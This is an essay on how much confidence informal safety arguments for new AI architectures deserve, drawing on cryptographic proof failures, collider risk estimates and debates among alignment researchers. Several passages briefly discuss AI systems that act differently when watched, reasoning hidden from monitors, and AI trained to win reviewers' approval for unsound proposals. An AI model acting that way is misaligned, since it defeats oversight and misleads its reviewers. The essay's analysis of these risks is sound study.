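# How much trust informal safety arguments for new AI architectures deserve

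## The question and the disagreement behind it

A safety argument is reasoning meant to show that a system will not cause a stated harm. Engineers have long made such arguments about aircraft, reactors and railway signals, and developers now make them about AI systems. Most AI safety arguments are informal, which means they are written in ordinary language and their steps are not precise enough for a machine to check.

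These arguments matter most when somebody proposes a new architecture, meaning the basic design of an AI system: its parts, how developers train them and how they produce behaviour. A new architecture has no operating record, whereas an airline can judge an airliner partly by the hours others have flown it. Developers can test a prototype, but it is usually smaller and weaker than the system people worry about, and existing tests were developed for older designs. For instance, some safety monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out in words before it answers. These monitors would not work on a design that did the same reasoning in long lists of numbers.

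The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people can judge it. They can judge some work by a number that everyone can see, and a good deal of ordinary science by experiments or formal methods. They can judge the rest, which he calls conceptual research, only by thinking and arguing, with no later result to check their conclusions against. His standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, and he rates the human record of judging such work as weak. He also includes any approach to alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) that nobody can yet test. Safety cases, which are structured written arguments that use evidence to show a system is acceptably safe for a given use, belong in this class at least in part. Even if all the evidence comes from experiments, somebody still has to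 combine it into an estimate of the risk.

Similar arguments in cryptography have received unusually hostile scrutiny. Cryptographers define what they mean by "secure" and publish an argument that a scheme meets the definition, and then strangers try to break it. The researchers Wei Dai and Paul Christiano have drawn nearly opposite lessons for AI from that history, and their dispute is hard to follow without some idea of what a cryptographer's argument looks like.

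### How a security proof is built

A security proof is a proof that anyone who breaks a cryptographic scheme, within a defined model, could also solve a problem believed to be hard. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, list four components: a description of the scheme, definitions, assumptions, and the proof itself. Ideally, they add, somebody also interprets the theorem for the people who will rely on it, as a fifth stage. Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption method is simple enough to show all five.

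In the scheme, the owner picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product N. To send a message, written as a number m below N, the sender squares m, divides by N and transmits the remainder c. Four different numbers generally lead to the same c. The owner can compute all four from the two primes and keep the one that makes sense as a message.

The definitions specify the adversary model, the formal statement of what an attacker can see, do and try to achieve. Here the attacker sees N and a remainder c made from a random m, has limited computing time, and wins by finding any number whose square leaves the remainder c. Modern definitions are stricter. In an example from Koblitz and Menezes, the attacker may make a number of queries to the system and wins by guessing, somewhat more accurately than a coin toss, which of two messages the sender encrypted.

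The assumption is that nobody can feasibly split N into its two primes.

The proof works by a reduction, which turns an attack on the scheme into a solution of the hard problem. Given a working attack, we choose a random number r, square it, and give the attack the remainder after dividing by N. The attack returns a number s whose square leaves the same remainder, so N must divide (r − s)(r + s). The input doesn't reveal which of the four possible numbers r was, so half the time s is neither r nor N − r. In that case r − s shares exactly one of the two primes with N, and Euclid's algorithm finds it quickly. Otherwise, we try again with a new r. For example, if N = 77 and r = 10, the remainder of 100 is 23. If the attack returns 45, whose square also leaves 23, the difference is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. A working attack would therefore give us a way to factor N, so if factoring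 is infeasible, no such attack exists.

A user of Rabin's scheme could get into trouble by misinterpreting the theorem, which covers only an attacker who observes without interacting with the owner. Some attackers might also be able to send remainders to the owner and see what they decrypt to, for example if a server answers automatically. Such an attacker picks r, sends the remainder of its square, receives some s, and factors N by the arithmetic above. The owner's server does what the imagined attack did in the proof, so the attacker gets the secret key even though the theorem is still true.

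Koblitz and Menezes still see value in such proofs. Writing one requires precision, and the result rules out whole classes of attack, so testers can spend their effort elsewhere. But Koblitz and Menezes would rather call it an "argument", because to most people "proof" suggests complete certainty and a text so technical that outsiders need not read it. Any well-educated person may try to follow an argument and question it.

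### Three kinds of failure

A proof is faulty if it contains an invalid step, even if its conclusion is true. For example, if someone forgot the unlucky draws in the reduction above and wrote that every answer yields a prime factor, their proof would be faulty but the theorem would still be true. The scheme would be just as secure, but nobody could know that until someone repaired the proof. Koblitz and Menezes hold that a proof with a gap or fallacy provides no assurance at all.

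In a model mismatch, the reasoning is valid, but the model differs from the real system in a way that matters. The server that decrypts on request is one example. Two of the problems Koblitz and Menezes describe are also mismatches: descriptions of a scheme that rely on the unstated assumption that every incoming value has the proper form, and definitions that understate what attackers can do. Every security proof relies on a modelling claim, which is that the formal model and definition match the real system and the real goal. However rigorous the rest is, this claim stays informal because it compares something formal with the real world.

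An empty guarantee is a true theorem that is too weak, or too dependent on doubtful assumptions, to support the decisions people base on it. Rabin's reduction needs about two runs of the attack. If a scheme's reduction needed 2^40 runs, and the underlying problem took 2^80 steps to solve, the proof would exclude only attacks of fewer than 2^40 steps, about a trillion, which an ordinary computer can run in minutes. Cryptographers call this a tightness gap.

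These categories are not perfectly distinct. Many proofs treat some component as ideal, for example by assuming that a scrambling function behaves like a truly random one. This counts as a doubtful assumption until an attacker exploits the difference between the real component and the ideal one, after which it counts as a model mismatch.

Informal arguments can fail in the same three ways. If a developer argues that a new architecture cannot deceive its users, they may make a bad inference, reason soundly about a simpler system than the one released, or establish something true but beside the point, such as that the system has no built-in goal of deceiving anyone.

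### What Dai and Christiano disagree about

Dai came to the subject from cryptography. He devised b-money, a scheme that would let people known only by pseudonyms pay one another and enforce contracts, and is involved with a company that makes software for SSH, a protocol for logging in securely to remote computers. Christiano earned a doctorate in learning theory and then ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. When Filan (2021) interviewed him, he was at the Alignment Research Center, developing ways to align future machine learning systems with human interests.

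Their exchange took place in online comment threads. In 2021 Christiano had described his work as alternating between proposing an alignment method and looking for a plausible story of how it fails. Dai asked why the analogy with cryptography did not make Christiano far more pessimistic, as it had Dai. He also asked what Christiano would do if nobody could reach high confidence in the definitions, assumptions and proofs. Christiano replied that he was not sure about the first question, but that walking through concrete cases in which people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways might persuade him.

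They took it up again in 2022, in the comments on a proposal by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, to build AI systems that would do alignment research. Leike argued that if judging alignment proposals is no easier than producing them, the field is in serious trouble anyway, because nobody could convince others that a good proposal was worth adopting. Dai expected the opposite problem, that people would be too easily convinced by informal arguments that look good but contain a hidden flaw. He also asked how people who did learn to distrust their sense of a good argument, and kept looking for flaws, would know when to stop and switch the system on. Christiano answered Dai that, in cryptography at least, judging is plainly easier than producing.

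Dai (2025) later gave the clearest illustration of this credulity in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, an essay from November 2025. He recounts being an intern in the cryptography department of a large software company when someone in another department wanted to put a pseudorandom number generator of their own invention in a product. Such a program expands a secret starting value into numbers that outsiders shouldn't be able to predict. The inventor had rejected the standard advice to use an established algorithm that had survived years of attempts to break it. Dai's boss wanted to settle the matter with a working attack and gave the job to Dai, who had no experience with this kind of code-breaking. Dai quickly found a clean attack, and the inventor gave up.

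Dai takes the story as typical. Cryptographers have seen confident designs broken so often that "don't roll your own crypto" has become part of their culture. The story is only one recollection about one amateur, and it supports both sides. The inventor misjudged his own design, as Dai would predict, but a novice refuted it quickly, which is roughly what Christiano would predict about checking. Dai's answer is that clean attacks are rare in applied philosophy, where he places AI alignment. A critic can usually show only that an idea has some odd consequence, and its author can accept the consequence and keep the idea.

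Some readers of the essay objected that the slogan suits software engineers but would be ruinous for researchers, whose job is to invent new ciphers. Dai had anticipated this in a footnote, which said that people should feel free to invent ciphers but should not deploy one until extensive review has produced a consensus that it is probably secure. Another reader pointed out that cryptographers can tell an amateur to use a proven standard, but ethics has no comparable standard. There is also none for any AI architecture that is new in the relevant sense.

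An idea can also look better because fewer people have scrutinised it. In an earlier comment, Dai worried that Christiano's research programme seemed more promising than that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that Christiano's approach had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as the institute's.

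#### Judging and producing

Christiano thinks it close to beyond question that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one, and he says the same of recognising attacks, good formal definitions, and good criticisms of those definitions. The gap between recognising good work and producing it is wide in mathematics and physics, and he guesses that alignment falls somewhere in the middle of the range across fields. When a reader looks at a proposal only briefly, fooling them is easier than doing good work, but he expects honest good work to become the easier way to win approval over a long evaluation in which informed critics point out flaws. Other participants pressed a counting argument, that persuasive bad proposals must vastly outnumber good ones, but it did not change his mind.

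Dai answered with the example of AES, the encryption standard that protects much of the world's data. He asked how much effort had gone into learning to recognise a good cipher, and how much into designing AES once people had that knowledge. The learning includes discovering every attack that a designer must worry about, such as differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the results differ. Dai guessed that the design work took something like 10 per cent as much effort as the learning. The learning is also unfinished, since nobody can prove AES secure.

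Dai offered the figure as a guess. It also doesn't fully answer Christiano's claim, because designers rely on known attacks as much as judges do, so the work of discovering those attacks shouldn't be counted as part of judging alone. The comparison does show that judging becomes easier as a field gains experience. A cryptographer can assess a new cipher fairly quickly today because people spent decades breaking earlier ones. Someone assessing the first safety argument for a new AI architecture has no comparable set of known attacks to draw on.

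The number of known attacks on AES is still growing, and AI systems now contribute to it. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) discusses an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, found by Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The attack does not break the full cipher, which repeats its scrambling step more times. The result supports Dai's position in that experts had studied AES for a quarter of a century without exhausting the attacks on it. It also partly supports Christiano, who argued in 2022 that known weaknesses would prompt a search for better alternatives once AI made the labour cheap. Finding weaknesses, at least, is getting cheaper.

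Both could be right about judging. Christiano grants that people often make mistakes, and judging can be easier than producing and still often go wrong. Which fact matters depends on the decision. A research manager choosing whether to hand work to AI systems needs to know how judging compares with producing, while someone deciding whether to run a dangerous system needs to know how often a proposal that passes review is bad. Leike drew a similar distinction in the same thread. He thought that rejecting good proposals is tolerable, since one can pay for more of them, but that accepting bad ones is not, and he doubted that unaided humans could avoid accepting them.

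#### Whether formalising helps

Dai thinks that making informal arguments formal is very hard and does little to fix their weakness, because the modelling claim stays informal. People still need an ordinary-language argument that a formal concept such as "harm" corresponds to the harm they care about.

Dai had written earlier that cryptographers needed decades to refine the word "security" into notions such as "indistinguishability under adaptive chosen ciphertext attack". Roughly, this means that an attacker who can have any other ciphertext decrypted on request still cannot tell which of two messages a given ciphertext contains. Rabin's scheme fails this test for the reason given above. Dai wrote that the earliest deployed public-key systems were all broken, although later ones built on them. He feared that AI safety would follow the same course more slowly, because its concepts are harder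 to define and its experiments harder to run. Ideas that were only roughly right might then do harm by making people feel safe enough to press ahead. Even cryptography's refined notion was not quite settled. Koblitz and Menezes cite a 2009 paper in which Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz found several discrepancies in the established definition of security against chosen ciphertexts.

Christiano interprets the same history more optimistically. In his experience, theorists can easily describe attacks on a practical system that its security model does not cover. He thought he could do this himself, as a layman with a theoretical background, for almost any system with a claimed security proof, and he proposed SSH as a test. In his view, the gaps in cryptographers' models were mostly obvious to theorists, and systems failed because their builders did not care enough to close those gaps. He also doubted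 that serious observers had ever thought security proofs ruled out every attack.

If he is right, model mismatches are mainly a problem of priorities, and an organisation that cared enough could find most of its own. But a theorist who can list twenty conceivable gaps has not yet said which of them will matter, and a developer under pressure to ship needs to know that.

#### Whether alignment has an attacker

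Christiano was also unsure about the analogy itself, because a cipher has to withstand opponents who already exist, while alignment seemed to him to be more about not creating an opponent in the first place. He did not know whether the two problems behave in the same way, or how much weight this difference deserved. In the discussion of Dai's 2025 essay, one reader argued instead that designers must treat a capable AI system as a potential adversary until somebody has solved alignment, and so cannot dismiss far-fetched scenarios.

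An attacker searches for the one weak point in an argument, while accidents and ordinary use expose it only by chance. If nothing in or around an AI system is searching for weak points, cryptography's record overstates the danger. But people do try to make AI systems misbehave, whatever the systems themselves are like, so this doubt applies to only part of the problem.

Before using a method whose failure would be catastrophic, Christiano would want more than an argument that it is safe. He would want proofs of the key properties that can be proved, and demonstrations of how the system could fail if a central claim were wrong. He would want developers to try hostile inputs, and to alter the training in ways that look as bad as possible while the safety argument still applies. He would also have them test other claims that rest on similarly structured arguments, to see how often such arguments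 turn out to be right.

### What the evidence has to settle

Most of the disagreement is about two factual questions: how often arguments that experts have accepted turn out to be wrong, and how long the errors survive. Dai's view requires that careful people, and not only overconfident amateurs, often make such errors.

When such arguments fail, is the fault in the reasoning or in the modelling claim? If it is mostly in the reasoning, formal checking would help much more than Dai allows.

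Christiano said in 2021 that he strongly expected someone had described the gap before anyone exploited it, at least for systems that had ever had formal scrutiny. This is unusually easy to test because it is a claim about dates and documents.

Does longer review by informed critics actually catch the flaws that a quick reading misses, or does it mostly add confidence?

And do arguments fail in the same ways in mathematics and safety engineering, where usually nobody is attacking?

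## How the chance of a flawed argument limits confidence

A careful safety study might put the chance that a new system will cause a catastrophe at one in a million. That figure rests on the assumption that the study's reasoning is right. Readers can't take this for granted, because even a convincing study may contain a mistake nobody has noticed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) showed that when the stated risk is very small, the chance of such a mistake can matter far more than the stated risk does.

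Their reasoning starts from a standard rule of probability:

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". The study supplies only P(harm | argument sound), here one in a million. Suppose the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk of harm is 10% if it is. The first product is just under one in a million, and the second is 0.10 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The total is about one in a thousand, a thousand times the study's figure. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a billion would barely change this total. To lower it, the developers would have to make a flaw less likely or less harmful.

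Doubt about an argument can raise or lower the estimated risk. If an argument concluded that a disaster was almost certain, the chance of a mistake would be a reason to expect it less. But when an argument puts the risk at one in a million, nearly any alternative is higher, so doubt usually raises the estimate. For moderate risks the correction hardly matters. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a 10% risk becomes 10.001%.

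How much a possible flaw should limit confidence depends heavily on P(harm | argument flawed). Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but this reasoning doesn't forbid dropping one. Ord and colleagues argue that a pencil has no plausible way of causing such a disaster, and that not dropping it is just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. If we replace the 10% in the example with one in a million, the total goes back to one in a million. A critic therefore has to argue for the 10% too, because anyone who picks that figure without a reason can make almost any project look reckless.

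Ord and colleagues also consider the chance that their own method is wrong. In their example, the method raises a stated risk of one in a billion to about one in a million. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the method is mistaken should still estimate the risk at about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure.

### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied the method to two particle accelerators, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Some people feared that collisions there might produce black holes that would swallow the Earth, or strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary atoms into more of itself. The usual reply was that cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions, many of them more violent, on the Moon and elsewhere, with no visible harm.

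An influential analysis of strange matter, which formed a key part of RHIC's safety report, put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis needed about 30 steps, including estimates of how often cosmic rays collide in empty space, how magnetic fields slow the debris and how often stars explode. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole analysis would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is more than a million times the limit it put on the annual risk.

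The safety argument turned out to have a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they still found the risk to be very low, at less than one in a trillion per year, but that figure depends on a complex model of planet formation that could also be wrong.

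*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal analysis of such cases, quotes an even bolder claim about the LHC, with the physicist Michelangelo Mangano speaking of probabilities below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be that sure that a physical theory is correct, or even that their own arithmetic is.

Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the risk people might accept, rather than estimating the true risk. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, then P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed) must be below about 1.5 in ten million. They assumed, generously in their view, that the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good grounds for a figure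 that low. They stressed that the numbers were illustrative, and concluded that the existing safety report shouldn't be treated as final.

The LHC has since run for years without causing a catastrophe. This is only weak evidence about who was right, because we would almost certainly have seen the same outcome even if the risk had been one in a million.

### Where the error rates come from

An argument about risk can go wrong in its theory, in the model built on that theory, or in the calculations. Ord and colleagues give examples of each. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from inside. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.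 NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

Errors of calculation correspond to faulty proofs, and inadequate theories and models correspond to model mismatches. Empty guarantees don't fit this scheme, because the argument behind an empty guarantee is sound and the mistake is inferring a low risk from it.

Ord and colleagues estimated an overall error rate from retractions of biomedical papers. Journals had retracted only about one paper in 16,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They based their estimate for arithmetic slips on hospital records, in which roughly 1 to 2% of drug doses were wrong. They guessed that risk analysts make one error per thousand simple calculations, since analysts are probably more careful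 than busy hospital staff. They also cited a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

The formula requires the share of safety arguments with a flaw serious enough to undermine the conclusion, and none of these figures measures that. Retractions understate serious error because many flawed papers are never retracted, though some retractions are for misconduct. The 11% figure consists largely of rounding and copying errors, many of which may not matter. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that there are no reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments.

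Automated checks have since produced much larger counts. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran a computational check on more than 65,000 mathematics papers and found error rates from 3.6% to 13.6%, depending on the field. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a similar check in which an AI checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 published AI papers. Part of the difference must come from what counts as a mistake, since more than a third of those flagged in the AI papers were problems with the text or cross-references.

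The conclusion of a flawed argument is often still true. Gwern's essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects anecdotes about this from mathematics. Ralph Boas, who saw many papers as an editor, reportedly said that most new results were true but that perhaps half the proofs were plainly wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition and could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems. If safety arguments were like these proofs, P(flawed) could be high while P(harm | argument flawed) stayed low. RHIC seems to fit this pattern.

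Mathematicians have a trained sense of which theorems are true, which may be why theorems with flawed proofs often turn out to be true anyway. Sandberg, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, doubts that anyone has a similar sense for risk assessment, which he calls an interdisciplinary, messy domain. Gwern quotes this doubt and admits that the evidence on mathematics is anecdotal too.

### What several arguments add

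The RHIC analysis was a chain of steps, and one bad step could ruin the result. Giddings and Mangano's 2008 analysis of black holes at the LHC instead gave a series of fallback arguments. They first argued that any such black hole would decay at once, as several different physical theories predict. If that was wrong, stable black holes should keep their electric charge, and any danger would already be evident from those made by cosmic rays. If that was wrong too, either a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet's natural lifetime, or similar black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues thought the combined argument was much stronger than any of its parts.

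Several independent arguments for safety can justify much more confidence than one. If any one of three arguments would be enough, and each has an independent 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

Suppose three arguments all depend on one assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false. If the assumption is true, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. The overall chance that they all fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. Adding ten more arguments that make the same assumption would not bring it below 5%. Three seemingly independent arguments for the safety of an AI system, based on its training, its test results and its behaviour under monitoring, might all assume that the system behaves the same way whether or not it can tell that someone is watching.

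Researchers can build a great deal of work on a shared assumption before anyone tests it. Topologists found a certain kind of exotic shape in dimensions 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62. Many expected the pattern to continue and developed a large body of conjectures on that basis. In 2009 Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel proved that no such shapes exist in dimension 254 or above. Brent's *Some Instructive Mathematical Errors* describes a smaller case, in which a mistake in a refereed journal led at least one later author to make further mistakes.

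A second check can share the assumptions of the first. Gwern quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming's story of being asked to check a calculation of the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The arithmetic seemed correct to Hamming, but he said he didn't know whether the formulas for how nitrogen and oxygen would react were right, since no experiment had reached the necessary energies. His colleague replied that he had wanted Hamming to check the arithmetic, not the physics.

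### What it means to pass review

Developers may say that reviewers have already approved their argument. How much this means depends partly on how many bad arguments the reviewers see. Imagine 100 proposals, of which 10 are sound. The reviewers pass 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones, so they approve 9 sound proposals and 18 unsound ones. In the notation of Bayes' rule:

P(sound | passed) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 1/3

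The reviewers judged 81 of the 100 proposals correctly, but a proposal that passed their review still has a 67% chance of being unsound. The opening example assumed only a 1% chance of a flaw.

If the reviewers passed only 5% of unsound proposals instead of 20%, the chance that a passed proposal is sound would rise from 33% to 67%. If they instead approved every sound proposal but still passed 20% of unsound ones, the chance would rise only to 36%. This is the arithmetic behind Leike's view that accepting bad proposals is much worse than rejecting good ones. Also requiring approval from a second panel with the original error rates would raise the chance from 33% to 69%, provided the second panel missed different flaws from the first.

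The share of submitted proposals that are sound matters just as much. If only one in 100 were sound, a proposal approved by the original panel would have a 4% chance of being sound. Researchers can plant errors to measure how often reviewers miss them, but they would need to know which proposals are sound to measure that share.

### Counting the proposals that look good

In the 2022 comment thread on Leike's post *Alignment MVP*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that, of all possible ten-page documents that would look like good alignment proposals to a human evaluator, only a tiny minority would actually be good. His reason was that being good is a complicated extra condition, and in such a large space each such condition shrinks the number of candidates exponentially. Another participant offered illustrative figures of 2^200 documents that look promising and 2^100 that are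 correct. With those figures, a random pick from the promising documents would be correct one time in 2^100, and selecting harder for a promising appearance wouldn't help.

Christiano replied that the same argument applies to human authors. It would imply that almost everything people write to look like good alignment work is persuasive but bad, which he considered only partly true. He also objected that the argument leads to the same conclusion for any evaluator who isn't near-perfect, even though the conclusion should surely depend on how good the evaluator is. He thought people would make better estimates if they imagined delegating the work to sociopaths. Wentworth answered that human authors can observe their own thinking, so they can trust the process that produced a proposal as well as the text.

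The count alone doesn't show that a convincing argument is probably flawed. Bad proofs that would fool a referee must also vastly outnumber correct ones, yet most new theorems are true if Boas was right. Mathematicians try to get the theorem right rather than picking at random from all convincing papers, so correct proofs make up a larger share of what they write. Wentworth accepts this, at least for human authors, in the answer about trusting the process.

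Christiano's reply is weaker when whoever produces the proposals is trying to pass review. Suppose a developer trains an AI system to win approval, and reviewers come to pass 80% of its unsound proposals. If 10% of proposals are sound, as before, a passed proposal is sound one time in nine, which is barely better than the 10% before review. Carlsmith makes a related point. People who judge a colleague's work usually have good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to do good research, but they may lack such evidence about an AI system. Reviewers who judge human proposals well could therefore do worse with AI proposals that look just as good.

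An experiment on research ideas gives both sides some support. In an earlier study, a language model generated about 4,000 seed ideas per topic, and a ranking program picked out the best. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers then carried out ideas written either by experts or by the model. According to figures in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), reviewers first scored the model's ideas 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. After the researchers had carried out the ideas, the scores were 4.13 and 4.78. The final difference was not statistically significant, but the scores for the model's ideas had fallen far more. Heavy selection for apparent quality went with disappointing results, as Wentworth would expect, and it also mattered who produced the ideas, as Christiano would expect. However, the model is old by now, and the experiment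 tested research ideas rather than safety arguments.

Wentworth later broadened his case in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, arguing that most goods in his house have faults that buyers don't notice, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. Critics replied that Christiano claimed only that judging is easier than producing, and that a buyer who overlooks a refrigerator's faults still couldn't build a better one.

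### Why a new architecture is the hardest case

People usually estimate P(flawed) from the failure rate in a reference class, a set of similar arguments. For a new architecture, there is no agreement on which arguments are similar. Retractions of biomedical papers suggest a figure as low as 0.1%, while Rivin's mathematics papers suggest 4 to 14%. Cryptographers have their own list of faulty published proofs. Gwern quotes Ord's remark that physicists at Berkeley made two major thermonuclear calculations one summer and got one wrong, which would suggest 50%. If a flawed argument leaves a 10% risk, the resulting risk could be anything from one in 10,000 to one in 20.

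The probability of harm if the argument is flawed is no easier to estimate. If one calculation about a collider's safety fails, physicists can still use evidence from old stars. For a new AI architecture, there may be little left to go on except general opinions about how dangerous AI is, and experts disagree widely about that. Reviewers are also at a disadvantage because, as one commenter on Wentworth's post observed, they must check whatever they receive, while people who produce something can stay within what they understand.

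*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) still defends using rough estimates. People who must decide have to rely on imprecise and disputed judgements, because doing nothing is also a decision. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, for example, had no large statistical trials to draw on.

Developers can also work backwards from the risk they will accept, as Ord and colleagues did for the LHC. Suppose a developer will accept a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, and the risk is 10% if the safety argument is flawed. The argument may then have at most a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If one proposal in ten is sound and reviewers pass 90% of the sound ones, they must pass no more than about one in 10,000 of the unsound ones to meet that limit, compared with the one in five that reviewers passed in the earlier example.

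## Security proofs that contained errors

Learning how often accepted arguments are flawed requires rechecking them for invalid steps. Cryptographers have done this for some of their best-known security proofs and found errors in the proofs for several schemes that people already relied on.

### OAEP: a secure scheme with a faulty proof

Bellare and Rogaway's 1994 paper *Optimal Asymmetric Encryption* proposed OAEP, a way of scrambling a message before encrypting it. OAEP works with any trapdoor permutation, a function that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can reverse. The usual choice is RSA, a public-key method.

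OAEP has two public scrambling functions, G and H. The sender adds a fixed run of zeros to the message x, picks a random string r, and computes

s = (x followed by zeros) ⊕ G(r)

t = r ⊕ H(s)

The operation ⊕ combines two bit strings, and applying it again with the same string undoes it. The sender transmits f(s, t). The owner of the secret reverses f to get s and t, recovers r as t ⊕ H(s), removes G(r) from s to get the message, and rejects the ciphertext if the zeros are missing.

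Bellare and Rogaway wanted OAEP to resist an attacker who can have other ciphertexts decrypted. Treating G and H as random functions, they proved that OAEP is "plaintext aware". Roughly, this means that anyone who makes a valid ciphertext must already know the message inside it, because an onlooker could work out the message from that person's queries to G and H. They then stated that plaintext awareness gives security against this attacker, and added, "We omit proofs of this, but the intuition is quite clear." The intuition was that an attacker gains nothing by decrypting a message they already know.

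But an attacker can also alter a ciphertext that somebody else made. Shoup, in *OAEP Reconsidered*, which he first circulated in 2000, showed why this undermines the argument. Let s*, t* and r* be the values inside the ciphertext under attack, and x* its message. Suppose the attacker could somehow find s* and t*. They choose a change Δ and build a new ciphertext from

s = s* ⊕ (Δ followed by zeros)

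t = t* ⊕ H(s*) ⊕ H(s)

When the owner decrypts this, t ⊕ H(s) equals t* ⊕ H(s*), which is r*. The zeros are still in place, so the owner accepts the ciphertext and returns x* ⊕ Δ, and the attacker removes Δ to get x*. The attacker never had to compute G(r*), because the original sender had already done so. The proof needed an onlooker who sees only the attacker's queries to be able to decrypt the ciphertext in the owner's place, but without a query for G(r*) the onlooker can't work out the message.

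This shows where the reasoning fails, but it isn't an attack on OAEP, since anyone with s* and t* could read the message directly. Shoup then proved that OAEP would be insecure with a trapdoor permutation that had a certain property. He couldn't show that such permutations exist, but he proved that no standard reduction could fill the gap. Standard reductions use the attacker and the permutation only through their inputs and outputs.

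The gap persisted partly because "plaintext aware" had two meanings. In 1998 a group of cryptographers gave the term a stricter definition and correctly proved that the stricter property was enough for full security. They also stated that OAEP was plaintext aware, without making clear in which sense. A reader could find valid proofs that OAEP was plaintext aware and that plaintext awareness was enough, and not notice that the proofs were about different properties. According to Shoup, the 1994 arguments supported only security against an attacker who loses access to decryption before seeing the target ciphertext.

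No successful attack prompted anyone to reread the proof either, because OAEP with RSA turned out to be secure. By then it was in wide use. *How to Encrypt Properly with RSA* (Pointcheval, 2002) recounts that OAEP became the natural successor to an older RSA standard that an attack had broken in 1998.

Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues gave a different proof in *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*. They assumed that an attacker can't recover even s from the ciphertext, which is stronger than the original assumption that an attacker can't recover s and t together. For RSA the two assumptions are equivalent. Shoup concluded that RSA-OAEP is secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design", because its security depends on algebraic features of RSA that the 1994 argument didn't use. The new reduction is also loose, and Boldyreva points out in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP*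 that the security it guarantees at practical settings is not very high.

### OCB2: a standard that attackers could break

Rogaway published OCB2 with a security proof in 2004, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) made it a standard in 2009. OCB2 performs authenticated encryption, which hides a message and lets the recipient detect tampering. Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, showed that an attacker could forge messages after obtaining the encryption of a single message whose content they mostly knew.

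OCB2 encrypts a message in blocks, using a cipher E such as AES and a secret mask Δ that changes with the block's position. For most blocks it applies the mask before and after the cipher, giving Δ ⊕ E(Δ ⊕ M) for an input M. For the last block it omits the second mask to save computation, giving E(Δ ⊕ M). Each version is secure when used alone. But if both run on the same input with the same mask, XORing their outputs cancels E(Δ ⊕ M) and reveals Δ, which has to stay secret.

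Rogaway knew this and had stated the rule that the two versions must never be used together in this way. He and everyone else overlooked that OCB2 could break the rule. An attacker can have a block encrypted in the middle of one message, then submit a forged, shorter ciphertext in which the same position comes last. The recipient's software then runs the faster version on the same input.

Inoue and Minematsu were rereading the security proof of OCB2 for educational purposes and looking for possible improvements when they noticed what seemed a tiny flaw. They believed the scheme was secure, so they first tried to repair the proof, and found forgeries only after several attempts failed. Two weeks after they published, another researcher announced an attack on message secrecy. Three days later Iwata (2018), in *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2*, showed how to recover whole messages.

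The repair adds one ⊕ to each encryption or decryption, but the repaired version is incompatible with the old one, and ISO moved to withdraw OCB2. The cryptographer Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying", though he noted that Rogaway had for years recommended a successor, OCB3, which seemed safe.

OCB2's flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, although the scheme had nearly every credential an outsider could ask for: an expert designer, a published proof, a standards body's approval and a good deal of outside study. In 2013 two researchers published a further security argument that covered OCB2, and they missed the flaw too. OAEP had similar credentials before Shoup found an error in its proof. A user could not have told from these credentials which of the two schemes was secure.

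### HMQV: a proof used to remove a defence

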